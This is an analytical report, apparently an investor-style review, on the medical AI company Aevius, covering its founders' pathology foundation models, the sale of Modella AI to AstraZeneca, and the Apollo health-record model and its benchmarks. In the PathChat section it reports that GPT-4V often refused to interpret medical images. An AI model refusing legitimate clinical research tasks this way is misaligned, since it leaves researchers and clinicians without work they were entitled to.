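CLAM used an image encoder built by others, which limited the quality of its patch vectors. In *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) replaced that encoder with UNI, which turns each patch into a vector. They trained UNI without diagnoses on over 100 million patches from 100,426 slides, most of them from the two main Mass General Brigham hospitals. During training, the network predicts the features of hidden parts of a patch, much as masked training on records predicts hidden events. It also learns to give matching outputs for different views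 of the same image.

The largest test used 5,564 Brigham slides covering 43 types of cancer. With UNI's vectors, the correct type was among the top five guesses for 93.8% of slides, 6.3 percentage points more than with the next-best encoder. The test favored UNI, because some of its training slides also came from Brigham, while the other pathology encoders were trained mainly on a public collection. None of the test slides were used to train UNI.

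The same paper shows how much a model can benefit from being tested on slides from a collection it trained on. REMEDIS, one of the rivals, scored 97.3% on kidney cancer types when the test slides came from the public collection it had trained on, and 79.0% when they came from elsewhere. (These are balanced accuracies, which count each type equally.) UNI, which had trained on neither source, scored 94.7% on the first set and 96.3% on the second. Its lead over another rival, CTransPath, on the outside kidney slides was only 2.4 points, which could easily be chance. On a harder task with outside data, sorting brain tumours into 30 types, UNI scored 67.5% and led by 16 points, which was very unlikely to be chance. UNI was therefore a real advance, but mostly on difficult problems.

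Chen and colleagues trained versions of UNI on about 1,400, 21,000 and 100,000 slides. Accuracy on the 43 cancer types rose by almost 8 points from the smallest set to the largest. If whole-record models behave similarly, Aevius's access to patient data will matter about as much as its founders' skill. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) describes the group's second version of UNI, trained on more than 200 million patches from over 350,000 slides. The same paper lists 3.1 million slides for the second version of Virchow, a rival model, so the founders' models are no longer trained on the most data.

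CONCH, which Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) presented in *A visual-language foundation model for computational pathology*, takes in text as well as images and maps an image and its description to nearby vectors. According to *Multi-Modal Foundation Models for Computational Pathology* (2025), it was trained on 16 million patches, more than 950,000 pathology texts and 1.17 million image–caption pairs. To classify an image without a prediction head, a user writes one caption for each possible diagnosis, and CONCH picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's.

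A later review, *From Algorithms to Assets*, credits CONCH with the best results of its time on 14 benchmarks. It also says that the model is weak on rare diseases when it has no labelled examples, and that its training and test data may overlap.

Another problem is that CONCH's accuracy depends on how captions are worded. *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025), an outside evaluation, tried ten wordings on the same images, such as "an image of adipose tissue" and a longer version that mentioned the stain. CONCH's balanced accuracy varied by up to 26 points depending on the wording, more than that of any other model tested, while the steadiest model's varied by 7. Any system that puts text and images into one space, as Apollo does, could have the same problem. Two doctors can describe the same swollen ankles in different words, and the difference should barely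 change the patient's representation.

### PathChat: questions and answers about a picture

PathChat takes a pathology image and a typed question and answers in text. To build it, Lu, Chen and colleagues further trained UNI on 1.18 million image–caption pairs and connected it to Llama 2, an open language model with 13 billion parameters (*A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology*, 2024). They then trained the whole system on about 457,000 instructions with example answers.

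The main test had 105 questions, each with a picture and ten possible diagnoses. PathChat got 78.1% right from the picture alone and 89.5% when the researchers added facts such as the patient's age, history and scan findings. Accuracy was much lower with those facts alone. This is decent evidence for the multimodal idea behind Aevius, since each kind of data contributed something the other lacked. But a pathologist had already chosen the important region of each slide, which is a good part of diagnosis.

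The best-known result is the comparison with GPT-4V, the image-reading model behind ChatGPT at the time. On 52 questions asked with only the image, PathChat scored 78.8% and GPT-4V 25%. Much of this gap arose because GPT-4V often declined to interpret medical images, and the researchers counted a refusal as a wrong answer after three attempts. GPT-4V answered only 28 of the questions and got 13 of those right, or 46%. PathChat was still clearly better on the same 28, with about 79% right, but its lead was 32 points instead of 54.

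In a second test, seven pathologists ranked answers to 260 open-ended questions without knowing which model wrote them. By the median pathologist's ranking, PathChat beat GPT-4V on 56.5% of questions and lost on 22.3%.

These results don't show how PathChat would compare with a general-purpose model from late 2026. GPT-4V is several generations old, and researchers no longer need to give a general model a hand-picked region of a slide. *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* (2025) tested general models on whole slides and compared them with ten pathology chat systems. Specialised medical models now have to win comparisons like this one, and their lead in 2024 is weak evidence that they are still ahead.

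### TITAN and the step from slides to records

TITAN is the closest of the five to what Aevius describes. It takes in a whole slide and returns one vector that users can apply to many questions. *A multimodal whole-slide foundation model for pathology*, by Ding, Wagner and colleagues, lists Le and Mahmood as the last two authors, the usual place for the work's supervisors.

*Integrating Radiomics and Computational Pathology to Predict Early Recurrence*, a pancreatic cancer study that used TITAN as a ready-made tool, describes how the model works. Software cuts the slide into patches of 512 × 512 pixels, and a newer version of CONCH turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers. TITAN arranges these vectors in a grid according to their patches' positions in the tissue. A transformer then passes information between patches, with a penalty that reduces attention between distant ones, and attention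 pooling combines the results into one vector.

CLAM kept each patch's vector as the encoder produced it, whereas TITAN can change the vector to reflect the surrounding tissue, so a cluster of immune cells can get a different vector when it sits beside a tumour. CLAM learned from labelled slides for one task at a time, while TITAN learned from 335,645 slides by filling in hidden patch vectors. According to the review *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, the team then matched slides to 182,862 medical reports and to captions that PathChat had written. The review also reports that TITAN consistently outperformed both plain averaging and ordinary attention pooling of vectors from the same patch encoder. Since all three methods started with the same patch vectors, the gain has to come from what TITAN does with them.

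Newer models have trained on more data here as well. *End-to-end multimodal pathology foundation model with clinical dialogue* (Vorontsov, Shaikovski and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM2, which was trained on 2.3 million slides, about seven times as many as TITAN. Outside researchers still test the founders' models. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a 2026 study of sarcomas, tested six foundation models under different stains and scanners, and three of them came from Mahmood's group.

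Much of this also applies to medical records. TITAN's design is close to the general method for representing a patient, with events in place of patches and time between entries in place of distance across the tissue. That method is to encode each piece, update each encoding using the others, and pool the results. Finding 20 important patches among 10,000 is difficult in much the same way as finding one biopsy result among years of routine blood tests. The founders also have experience with long inputs. The lung slides from surgery in the CLAM study averaged almost 25,000 patches, compared with a median of 338 tokens per patient in the MIMIC-IV hospital database.

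Other things don't carry over from slides to medical records. A scanner records every part of a tissue slice, but a medical record contains a blood test only if somebody ordered it. All the patches in a slide also come from the same moment, so a slide model never has to handle a four-year gap or a prescription that changed what happened next.

The biggest difference is probably that most of the tests above were for diagnoses already visible in the tissue, which a trained pathologist could often make. A patient's kidney failure three years from now may not be visible in any record, because it depends partly on events that have not happened yet. An AUROC of 0.97 for naming a kidney cancer therefore doesn't show how well a forecasting model can perform.

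These tests also compared a model's answers with known diagnoses or with pathologists' preferences. They did not measure whether using the models improved doctors' decisions or patients' outcomes. The five papers are strong evidence that the founders can build large medical models and compare them with serious rivals, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a model of the whole record would improve care.

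### Modella AI and AstraZeneca

The founders' commercial record is mainly Modella AI, a cancer-focused Boston company that all four helped start. It made foundation models that combine several kinds of medical data, and AI agents that use those models. These products are similar in type to TITAN and PathChat.

Modella AI (2026) announced on 13 January 2026 that the drug company AstraZeneca, its main known customer, had bought it. The two companies had signed a multi-year agreement in July 2025. Modella said its platform would become part of AstraZeneca's cancer research and development, to support clinical trials and the search for biomarkers. World Pharma Today reports that Aradhana Sarin, AstraZeneca's finance chief, described the earlier partnership as a successful "test drive", and that the purchase let AstraZeneca keep Modella's data, models and AI staff in-house.

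AstraZeneca had about six months to work with Modella's technology before buying the company, and it had the expertise to judge it. That makes the sale a better sign than a purchase alone would have been. But AstraZeneca was judging a tool for drug research, and a company can use software to look for biomarkers without a regulator having cleared it for diagnosing patients. The sale is therefore little evidence of how well Modella's models would perform in a clinic.

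It is also hard to tell how successful the sale was. Reuters' *AstraZeneca to acquire Modella AI to speed oncology drug research* (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose financial terms. Davis says the Aevius round matters because the founders have already built and sold one clinical AI company. That counts in their favor, since many start-ups never find a buyer. But Insight Partners may know more than the public, which cannot tell whether the sale made Modella's investors rich or mostly bought a team of engineers at a modest price.

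#### Who went to AstraZeneca, and who may work on cancer

Four members of Modella's founding team announced a new company ten months after the sale, which matters if AstraZeneca bought Modella partly for its people. Jorge Reis-Filho, who leads AI for science innovation at AstraZeneca, welcomed Modella's "talented team" in a post that appears in OncoDaily's *AstraZeneca Acquires Modella AI to Advance Global AI-Driven Oncology R&D*. Gabi Raia, who was not one of the four, spoke for Modella about the sale. Reuters gave Raia's title as chief commercial officer, while Pharmaceutical Technology gave it as chief executive.

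No public source establishes which employees moved to AstraZeneca, or whether any of the four founders worked there before starting Aevius. Mahmood apparently kept an academic post. *Jorge Reis-Filho*, an OncoDaily page about Apollo from after the sale, still lists Mahmood as an associate professor at Harvard.

There is also no public information on whether the sale limits what Aevius may do in cancer. Such a limit would be normal, since buyers often require founders to stay out of the same business for a few years. It could also cost Aevius a lot of revenue. The company plans to sell to drug makers and lists pathology among the data its models use. Pathology data are most useful in cancer, where drug companies also run a large share of their trials. A cancer drug company should ask about any such limit before signing a contract with Aevius, though it wouldn't affect a hospital that wants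 to predict kidney failure.

AstraZeneca now owns whatever belonged to Modella, including any rights it held to the founders' older models. The research models came from the hospital, and Mass General Brigham disclosed in its announcement of UNI and CONCH that Lu and Mahmood were among the inventors on two provisional patent filings for the methods. Anyone can download UNI for academic research, according to the review *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and “copilots” in cancer pathology*. A company would normally need a commercial licence to sell a product built on it. Aevius may have one. If it doesn't, it can still train a new slide encoder with enough slides, since its founders know how.

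#### An AstraZeneca executive on Apollo

In spring 2026, Reis-Filho praised Apollo, the founders' whole-record model, in a post that OncoDaily reproduced. He wrote that representations of this kind "are no longer a thesis or hypothesis", and he expected earlier risk prediction and better matching of patients to trials. He also wrote that it "will be essential" to choose the right uses and benchmarks and to rigorously validate whatever people build on the model.

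Reis-Filho knows the field well, but he has reason to favor these researchers. A few months earlier, he had announced the purchase of their previous company and called it a significant step in AstraZeneca's AI strategy, so praise for their next project also reflects well on that decision. His call for validation deserves more weight than his praise because he had no such reason to make it.

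## Apollo tested on held-out patients from one hospital system

The April 2026 paper on Apollo by Zhang and colleagues is the closest public evidence on what Aevius proposes. All four Aevius founders are among its eleven authors. Zhang and colleagues wrote that Apollo lays the foundation for "computable medicine", and seven months later Aevius launched with the mission, as Dina quotes it, to "make medicine computable". Apollo's design also closely resembles the one Aevius proposes.

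Aevius does not appear to have confirmed publicly that its product contains Apollo, Apollo's code or anything trained on the same records, so a technical link between the two is still an inference. The author order is another reason for caution, because in this field the first few authors usually did most of the hands-on work and the last ones supervised. Andrew Zhang, Tong Ding and Sophia Wagner come first on the Apollo paper, Lu and Pettit are fifth and sixth, and Le and Mahmood are last. It is unclear whether Aevius has hired any of the first three.

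### The records and the model

Apollo's data cover 33 years at a major US hospital system, almost certainly Mass General Brigham, where the research group works. They consist of 25 billion records on 7.2 million patients, an average of about 3,500 per patient. The typical patient probably has far fewer, since people with long illnesses raise the average.

Apollo was "trained and evaluated" on 7.2 million patients, according to the paper's abstract. Mahmood's announcement, which OncoDaily reproduced, less precisely describes it as trained on all of them. The researchers held out 1.4 million patients for testing, so if those are part of the 7.2 million, Apollo was trained on at most 5.8 million. That is still more than twice the 2.57 million used to train CLMBR-T-base, the Stanford model.

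The records contain 28 modalities, including pathology images and clinical notes. Medications, diagnoses and laboratory tests probably count as three separate modalities, although all are structured data. Hospitals have blood tests for most patients but tissue slides for only a minority, so an average score over all patients mostly reflects the common modalities. Researchers could measure what the slides contribute with an ablation, comparing Apollo with a version that never received slides, on patients who have them.

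The records span three decades, during which the coding systems changed. Until the end of September 2015, American clinics recorded uncomplicated type 2 diabetes as 250.00, and from October they used E11.9. A model that treated these codes as unrelated would represent one disease as two. Apollo places its more than 100,000 kinds of event in one shared space, and training should put the two diabetes codes close together because they occur alongside the same drugs and blood tests.

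Zhang and colleagues call this space an "atlas of medical concepts". Apollo treats each patient's care as a sequence of structured and unstructured events and compresses the sequence into one vector.

If Apollo was trained by masking, as BEHRT was, and Aevius follows the same design, its model would have to reprocess a patient's whole history, 3,500 records on average, at each refresh. A hospital could easily do this overnight, but doing it within seconds of every new result, for every patient on the wards, would take much more computing power.

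### The 322 tasks

The researchers created 322 tasks for the 1.4 million held-out patients. The questions in this table are examples of each kind of task and may not come from the paper.

| Kind of task | Number | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Onset of a new disease | 95 | Will this patient develop heart failure within three years? |
| Disease progression | 78 | Will this patient with a narrowed heart valve die within two years? |
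| Treatment response | 59 | Which patients on this drug will do well? |
| Adverse events of treatment | 17 | Will this patient on a blood thinner have a major bleed? |
| Hospital operations | 12 | Will this patient be back in hospital within a month? |
| Retrieval | 61 | Which other patients have a similar illness? |

The first five kinds are forecasts, 261 in all. A forecasting test on patient representations normally has five steps.

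1. Pick a date in the patient's past, such as 1 March 2018.
2. Remove everything in the record after that date.
3. Have the model compress what is left into a vector.
4. Have a prediction head turn the vector into a risk.
5. Check the removed part of the record to see whether the outcome occurred.

Step 2 is harder than it looks because a database may file a biopsy result under the date of the biopsy. If a surgeon takes a biopsy on 27 February and the laboratory reports cancer on 6 March, a model making a forecast on 1 March would then receive a result that no doctor had yet. *Saga* (Li, Tian and Su, 2026), a paper on a similar model for cancer patients, deals with this by storing two dates for every event, when it happened and when the information became available, and removing any event for which either date is later than the forecast.

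To score retrieval tasks, researchers usually choose a label, such as a diagnosis, and count how many of the patients nearest to a given one share it. If 5% of all patients have lupus and six of the ten nearest neighbours of a lupus patient also have it, the search finds 12 times as many lupus patients as random selection would on average. The chosen label determines which patients count as similar, but a doctor may have a different kind of similarity in mind. Apollo also accepts text and images as queries, so a user could describe a patient in a sentence and get matching records back.

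The breadth of the test is its best feature. A team can tune a model to one disease until it scores well, but good scores are much harder to get by tuning or luck across hundreds of tasks that share one representation. This breadth also suits the commercial plan, which depends on customers reusing one vector for many purposes. But the 322 tasks are far from independent evidence. They all use the same hospitals, database and vectors, so a flaw in any of these would affect many scores at once.

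The tasks overlap with most of what Aevius plans to sell. There are separate groups of tasks for forecasting, tracking a disease and finding similar patients, but none for selecting patients for clinical trials. Mahmood listed trial matching among Apollo's possible uses. Retrieval is the closest task in the test, but finding patients with a similar illness is easier than applying twenty exact entry criteria.

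### The scores and what to compare them with

CAP Today highlights two of Apollo's results. The first is an AUROC of 0.87 for predicting death from melanoma. Doctors already know the cancer's stage, which is highly informative. Nearly everyone survives for five years if the melanoma is still confined to the skin, compared with about a third once it has reached distant organs. The second result is a balanced accuracy of 0.97 for predicting which hospital patients will depend on dialysis. When there are only two possible outcomes, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of cases the model identifies and the share of other patients it correctly rules out. The figure is impressive, but severe kidney failure shows up clearly in blood tests, and a short rule based on those tests might do nearly as well.

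Both scores therefore need a baseline, and CAP Today gives none. The simplest baseline would use only the patient's age and sex. If Apollo beat it on most of the 95 onset tasks, its vectors would have to contain information about future disease that age and sex don't provide.

An average over 95 diseases could hide a failure on one of them, so a customer interested in one disease should ask for the result on that disease. Some diseases may be so rare that even 1.4 million patients include too few cases for a clear result. Others may be hard to predict.

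Age and sex are also an easy baseline to beat, and no doctor estimates the risk of diabetes from them alone. The obvious test is HbA1c, since people between 5.7% and 6.4% are at high risk of crossing the threshold for diabetes. A formula with age, weight and the latest HbA1c would almost certainly do much better than age and sex. It might come close to Apollo, in which case most of Apollo's advantage over age and sex would come from reading one blood test.

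Such formulas already exist for heart failure. A presentation from OHDSI (2026), a research network for health data, lists the ten inputs of one of them, the ARIC score: age, race, sex, coronary heart disease, blood pressure, blood pressure medication, diabetes, smoking, heart rate and body mass index. A hospital can find nearly all of these in its records. *Electrocardiogram-based artificial intelligence to predict incident heart failure risk* compared a different model with a 15-component score at Massachusetts General, Brigham and Women's and a third Boston hospital. This is a harder test than a comparison with age and sex, and the same hospitals' data evidently allow it.

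Pretrained models do not always beat simpler methods. In *Labrador*, Bellamy, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found that two models pretrained to fill in masked laboratory results did not consistently beat XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees. CLMBR-T-base explained 70.5% of the variation in length of stay at an Italian hospital, against 68.5% for simple counts of codes, but the counts did better in oncology and rehabilitation (*Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*). Apollo has far more kinds of data than these models, so it may well have a larger advantage. But its lead over a sensible formula that includes age and sex would be no larger than its lead over age and sex alone.

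A high AUROC can also come from easy comparisons. In a health system that treats adults of all ages, age alone is enough to rank many random pairs of patients, such as a 74-year-old and a 31-year-old at risk of heart failure. A cardiologist is more likely to wonder which of several 70-year-olds with high blood pressure needs attention first. Within that group, Apollo's AUROC would probably be lower than it is over all patients, and a baseline of age and sex would score not much above 0.5. The gap between Apollo and the baseline could be larger or smaller than it is over all patients.

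### What an AUROC of 0.88 means for 10,000 patients

Suppose a hospital uses a model with an AUROC of 0.88, close to Apollo's score for melanoma deaths, to predict heart failure among 10,000 patients, 200 of whom (2%) will develop it within three years. The hospital flags patients who score above a threshold it chooses. Under standard assumptions about how the scores are distributed, one possible threshold would flag 80% of the patients who will develop heart failure (80% sensitivity) and leave 80% of the others unflagged (80% specificity).

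| | Will develop heart failure | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 1,960 | 2,120 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 7,840 | 7,880 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,120 flagged patients, 160 (about 7.5%) will develop heart failure. False alarms outnumber true ones because there are 49 times as many healthy patients as patients who will develop heart failure.

The share of flagged patients who would develop heart failure depends heavily on how common the disease is. With the same model and threshold, it would be only 3.9% at a rate of 1%, and 31% at a rate of 10%, which is more like a clinic for elderly patients with heart trouble. In the electrocardiogram study, 3.5% of test patients at Massachusetts General and 3.8% at Brigham and Women's had heart failure events over a follow-up of up to ten years, so the example's rate of 2% in three years is a reasonable guess but may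 be too high.

That may be good enough for offering a cheap blood test for strain on the heart, but it would be hard to justify giving 2,120 people a drug with serious side effects in order to reach 160.

A better model can still save a clinic a lot of work. A model with an AUROC of 0.77 would have to flag about 4,270 people to catch the same 160 patients, so raising the AUROC to 0.88 would halve the number of follow-up tests.

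A hospital can also choose a stricter threshold. At 95% specificity, the model would flag about 590 people, including 101 of the 200 future cases. About one in six flagged people would be true cases, and the model would miss the other 99.

Missing half the cases is a serious drawback in screening, but it hardly matters to a drug company testing a new way to prevent heart failure. The trial can only show a benefit if enough participants would otherwise fall ill. If it needs 170 cases within three years, the company would have to enrol 8,500 ordinary patients, but only about 1,000 above the strict threshold. It could find those 1,000 by running the model on the records of 17,000 people. Statisticians call this prognostic enrichment. It may be the best commercial use of a forecast like Apollo's, because a false alarm takes up a place in the trial rather than giving someone a wrong diagnosis.

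### Weak results on the side effects of drugs

The forecasts of adverse events are more uneven. A benchmark website lists nine of the 17 scores and attributes them to the paper by Zhang and colleagues.

| Adverse event | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes after corticosteroids | 0.866 |
| Type 2 diabetes after antipsychotics | 0.841 |
| Angioedema (sudden swelling) on ACE inhibitors | 0.821 |
| Heart muscle disease after anthracycline chemotherapy | 0.771 |
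| Major heart events on levothyroxine, with past heart failure | 0.712 |
| Low blood sugar on sulfonylureas | 0.693 |
| Major bleeding on oral blood thinners | 0.675 |
| Overactive thyroid on amiodarone | 0.673 |
| Underactive thyroid on amiodarone | 0.638 |

These figures are second-hand and less trustworthy than the ones in the abstract. The website omits the baselines and ranks each of these results third without naming the first or second.

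If the figures are right, they follow a plausible pattern. The two highest scores are for diabetes, a common disease that routine blood tests can usually warn of years ahead, whether or not the patient takes a steroid. The lowest scores are for problems that depend more on how one person's body handles one drug. A major bleed can follow a fall, a missed dose adjustment or a new painkiller from the supermarket, any of which may be missing from the record beforehand. Angioedema fits the pattern less well, since it is also an individual reaction.

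The model's AUROC of 0.638 is too low to be of much use to a doctor. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often disturbs the thyroid, so doctors test the thyroid of everyone who takes it, typically every six months. If 100 out of 1,000 patients on the drug were going to develop an underactive thyroid, the model could flag about 60% of them, along with about 40% of the other 900. Of the 420 flagged patients, 14% would develop the problem, compared with 7% of the 580 unflagged patients. A 7% risk is high enough that doctors would still test the unflagged patients, so the model would change nothing unless somebody wanted to test the flagged patients more often.

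### What "treatment response" measures

Drug companies will probably be most interested in the 59 treatment-response tasks, which are also the easiest to misread. These forecasts rank patients who received a treatment by their predicted outcomes, but do not compare one treatment with another.

Take two invented cancer patients who are candidates for the same drug.

| | Risk of death within two years with the drug | Risk without it |
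|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 70% | 90% |
| Patient B | 20% | 20% |

A model trained on treated patients estimates only the first column. Even if its estimates are perfect, it will rank B above A, because B has a mild form of the cancer. A reader could easily take this to mean that B responds to the drug, but the drug does nothing for B and prevents one death in five among patients like A. A hospital that reserved the drug for predicted "responders" would therefore give it to B instead of A.

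This problem is separate from confounding, where sicker patients are more likely to get the drug. It would arise even if doctors chose whom to treat by coin toss, if the model was trained only on the treated patients. Cancer researchers distinguish prognostic markers, which indicate how a patient will do, from predictive markers, which indicate how much a treatment will help. To find a predictive marker, researchers need comparable patients who did not get the treatment, preferably from a randomised trial.

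Zhang and colleagues accurately describe these tasks as forecasts. Li and colleagues go further, warning that a change in their cancer model's predicted risk after someone edits the treatment does not estimate that treatment's effect. Aevius should print a similar warning on any product that ranks treated patients.

### Diagnoses that were already on their way

In a medical record, a disease counts as new on the day someone enters its code, even though the patient was already ill and the doctor often already suspected it. For example, a woman sees her doctor on Monday with swollen ankles and shortness of breath. The doctor orders a blood test and a heart scan and prescribes a diuretic to remove fluid. The diagnosis of heart failure goes into the record on Friday. A model that predicts heart failure from the record on Wednesday is right, but the doctor already suspected it.

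Cases like this count as successes in a three-year forecast, just like a patient flagged two years before diagnosis. A single AUROC doesn't separate the two, but researchers can do so by leaving a gap after the prediction date and counting only diagnoses made, say, at least six months later. If a score of 0.88 for heart failure barely changed with such a gap, that would be strong evidence of early warning. If it fell to 0.80, a good part of the original score would have come from recognising investigations already in progress.

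As evidence of what Apollo relies on, Zhang and colleagues report that its predictions line up with markers doctors would recognise. They used feature attribution, a family of methods for estimating how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. The simplest method removes an event from the patient's record and runs the model again. If a patient's predicted risk of heart failure is 30% with a certain blood test in the record and 18% without it, the test contributed 12 percentage points.

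This check is useful because it can expose a model that relies on something irrelevant, such as the name of the clinic. It is less good at distinguishing early warning from late recognition. In the example above, the diuretic would probably get a high attribution, and a cardiologist would agree that it makes sense, since another doctor had already guessed the diagnosis.

### Test patients from the training hospitals

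Apollo was not trained on the 1.4 million test patients, so it cannot have scored well by memorising their histories. But the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients. The same laboratories analysed their blood, the same clinics chose the codes, and many of the same doctors wrote the notes. CAP Today's commentary also notes that the data come from many sites but a single network, and that other institutions have different laboratory routines, slide scanners, reporting conventions and patients.

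This matters much less for Mass General Brigham itself. If the health system used Apollo on its own patients, the held-out test would be close to real use, except for the passage of time. A test on past patients can cover the same years as the training data, while a model in use forecasts from current records. If a hospital changes its record software or starts using a new drug, patterns the model learned from older records may no longer hold.

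Li and colleagues tested for both problems. They trained their model, Saga, on cancer patients from some of 112 centres, then tested it on ordinary held-out patients, on patients who entered the data after a cutoff date, and on patients from centres that had supplied no training data. Its AUROC for predicting whether a cancer would progress within a year was 0.882, 0.871 and 0.856 respectively. The ordinary held-out score was therefore too optimistic, but only by about 0.01 for later patients and 0.03 for new centres. This is mildly encouraging for Apollo, but it isn't a substitute for testing Apollo elsewhere, because Saga covers only cancer and was trained on data from many centres, which probably made it less dependent on the practices of any one of them.

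Records from one health system can also miss diagnoses that researchers need to check Apollo's forecasts. Patients move, change insurers and have emergencies in other cities. If a man from Boston develops heart failure and goes to a hospital outside the network, his record at Mass General Brigham may never show it. Researchers would then count him as free of heart failure, and if Apollo had flagged him, they would count a correct warning as a false alarm.

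That error makes the model look worse than it is, but the same gap in the records can also make it look better. People who often visit the network's hospitals have more chances to be diagnosed there. A model can therefore raise its score by predicting who will keep coming back, which is easy to estimate from the number of past appointments. In an extreme case, two patients have the same chance of heart failure, but one sees a Brigham cardiologist twice a year and the other has moved to Florida. A model that ranks the first patient as higher risk will usually be scored as correct. Insurance claims, which cover care at any hospital, or a national death register would give a more complete set of outcomes to test against.

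## Controlled comparisons with simpler models and language models

Researchers have to test a pretrained model and a simpler method on the same patients and outcomes to learn whether a hospital needs a model like Apollo, because Apollo's scores on held-out patients don't show whether a simpler method could match them. The comparisons in this section test most of what Aevius has described, including a reusable vector, several modalities and a lot of training data, but none of them includes Apollo or an Aevius product.

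### Counting codes

The usual simple method starts with a table. Each row is a patient, each column is a medical code, and each cell holds the number of times the code appears in the patient's record before the prediction date. Many versions repeat the columns for different periods. *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (2026) describes a version with separate counts for the last 90 days and the 90 days before that.

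The table then goes to logistic regression or, more often, to boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. The first tree might give a higher risk to everyone with two or more kidney disease codes in the past year. The second is trained on the first tree's errors and corrects part of them. For example, if the first tree underestimates the risk of patients who also take a diuretic, the second might raise it. A few hundred such corrections can make a good model. XGBoost and LightGBM are the common software packages. *PedsFM* (2026), a paper on children's records, uses XGBoost as its baseline because it was the strongest in earlier studies.

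Counting codes discards the order of events, but it is still hard to beat when labels are plentiful, meaning that the hospital knows the outcomes of many past patients. Much of what a record reveals about future kidney failure lies in which codes appear and how often. Boosted trees can search thousands of columns for the ones that matter for this outcome, whereas a prediction head can use only a few hundred numbers, which a model computed before kidney failure was chosen as the outcome to predict.

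With few labels, the search picks up codes that match the outcome only by chance. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have the outcome, and the table has 5,000 codes that each appear in a random 2% of patients. About 13 of those codes will appear in at least two of the patients with the outcome and in none of those without it. They will look like strong warning signs but have no predictive value. A pretrained vector has far fewer columns, and related codes already affect it in similar ways, so pretraining should help most when labels are few.

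Count tables also vary in how much information they contain. The simplest kind shows that a patient had an HbA1c test but not the result. *PedsFM* adds the mean, median, minimum, maximum and spread of the patient's measurements. Even a crude use of test results can work well. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) cites earlier work in which predicting that a patient's next laboratory result would match the latest one was more accurate than both record foundation models and GPT-4o. A claim to have beaten "the baseline" therefore means little unless we know whether the baseline used test results.

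### Six pretrained models at Columbia

The most careful comparison is the FoMoH benchmark in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*. Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) pretrained six models of about 120 million parameters each on records from Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York, which has data on 6.7 million patients. They then froze the models and fitted a logistic regression head for each of 14 tasks, using up to 100,000 labelled examples. Three tasks involved hospital outcomes (death, a long stay and readmission) and 11 involved diseases.

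For each disease, the researchers included only patients who were already at risk, such as overweight people over 35 for type 2 diabetes. This removes many of the easy comparisons that raise an AUROC. The baseline was the best of four simple models on each task, and two of the four could use test results as input.

| Model | Trained to predict | Average AUROC, many labels | Average AUROC, few labels |
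|---|---|---|---|
| MOTOR | time until each event | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| CEHR-GPT | next event | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Best simple baseline | (no pretraining) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | next event | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Llama | next event | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| CEHR-BERT | masked events | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| CORE-BEHRT | masked events | 0.68 | 0.59 |

(Llama here is only the architecture of the well-known language model, trained from scratch on medical codes.)

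Only MOTOR was clearly better than the baseline. It is trained to predict the time until each of about 8,000 codes next appears in the record, which is close to what a prediction head has to do later. The two masked models, CORE-BEHRT and CEHR-BERT, came last. CORE-BEHRT's data didn't include laboratory tests or procedures, which may explain its score. But CEHR-BERT used the same kinds of data as CEHR-GPT, which is trained to predict the next event, and CEHR-GPT did better when labels were plentiful.

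With many labels, MOTOR scored higher than the baseline on 11 of the 14 tasks, but about half of its average lead came from coeliac disease, where it scored 0.789 against 0.581. Without that task, the average lead falls from roughly 0.03 to 0.015. Both coeliac scores are uncertain because so few patients developed the disease. The result for type 2 diabetes (0.809 against 0.714) is more reliable, and the difference for heart attacks was small (0.845 against 0.828).

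The baseline beat all six models on schizophrenia, chronic lymphocytic leukaemia and, narrowly, stroke. Jeanselme and colleagues suggest that pretraining fails to capture rare conditions, since fewer than 1% of patients had the leukaemia or a stroke. Rarity can't be the whole explanation. Judging from the published error scores, coeliac disease and lupus were about as rare as the leukaemia, and MOTOR did better than the baseline on both. Schizophrenia affected about one in five patients in its group, yet MOTOR did worse than the baseline by 0.048. The leukaemia often first shows up as a high white cell count, so perhaps a single raw test result predicts it better than a compressed history does, but nobody has tested this.

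Retraining the whole model for a task, instead of only fitting a head, did not reliably close the gap on the three tasks where the researchers tried it. They also found that pretraining worsened calibration when labels were scarce. MOTOR's predicted risks were then off by 8 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for the baseline, although MOTOR ranked patients better.

### Language models as rivals and as encoders

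Aevius argues that text-only language models have to reconstruct a patient's context for every question. In two studies, researchers wrote out coded records as text and tested such models on them.

*Disease Risk Prediction Using Structured EHR Data* (Mao, Prasadha and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with Stanford's CLMBR and with Med-BERT, a masked record model whose second version was trained on more than 50 million patients. The differences were small on three datasets of 31,000 to 60,000 patients. For heart failure in people with diabetes, Med-BERT reached an AUROC of 0.854, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters reached 0.847, and boosted trees reached 0.833. According to the abstract, record models did better on the larger datasets, but in the results table language models scored higher on one of the three, pancreatic cancer in hospital records (0.830 against 0.822).

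These tests used only diagnosis codes. On a smaller Stanford dataset, with 3,810 patients and 199 cases of pancreatic cancer, the researchers varied how much of each patient's record each method received.

| Method | Diagnoses | Plus drugs and procedures | All codes, including tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on counts | 0.752 | 0.776 | 0.903 |
| CLMBR | 0.827 | 0.863 | 0.829 |
| Med-BERT, second version | 0.853 | 0.850 | not tested |
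| Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned | 0.861 | 0.867 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3 8B as encoder | not tested | not tested | 0.908 |

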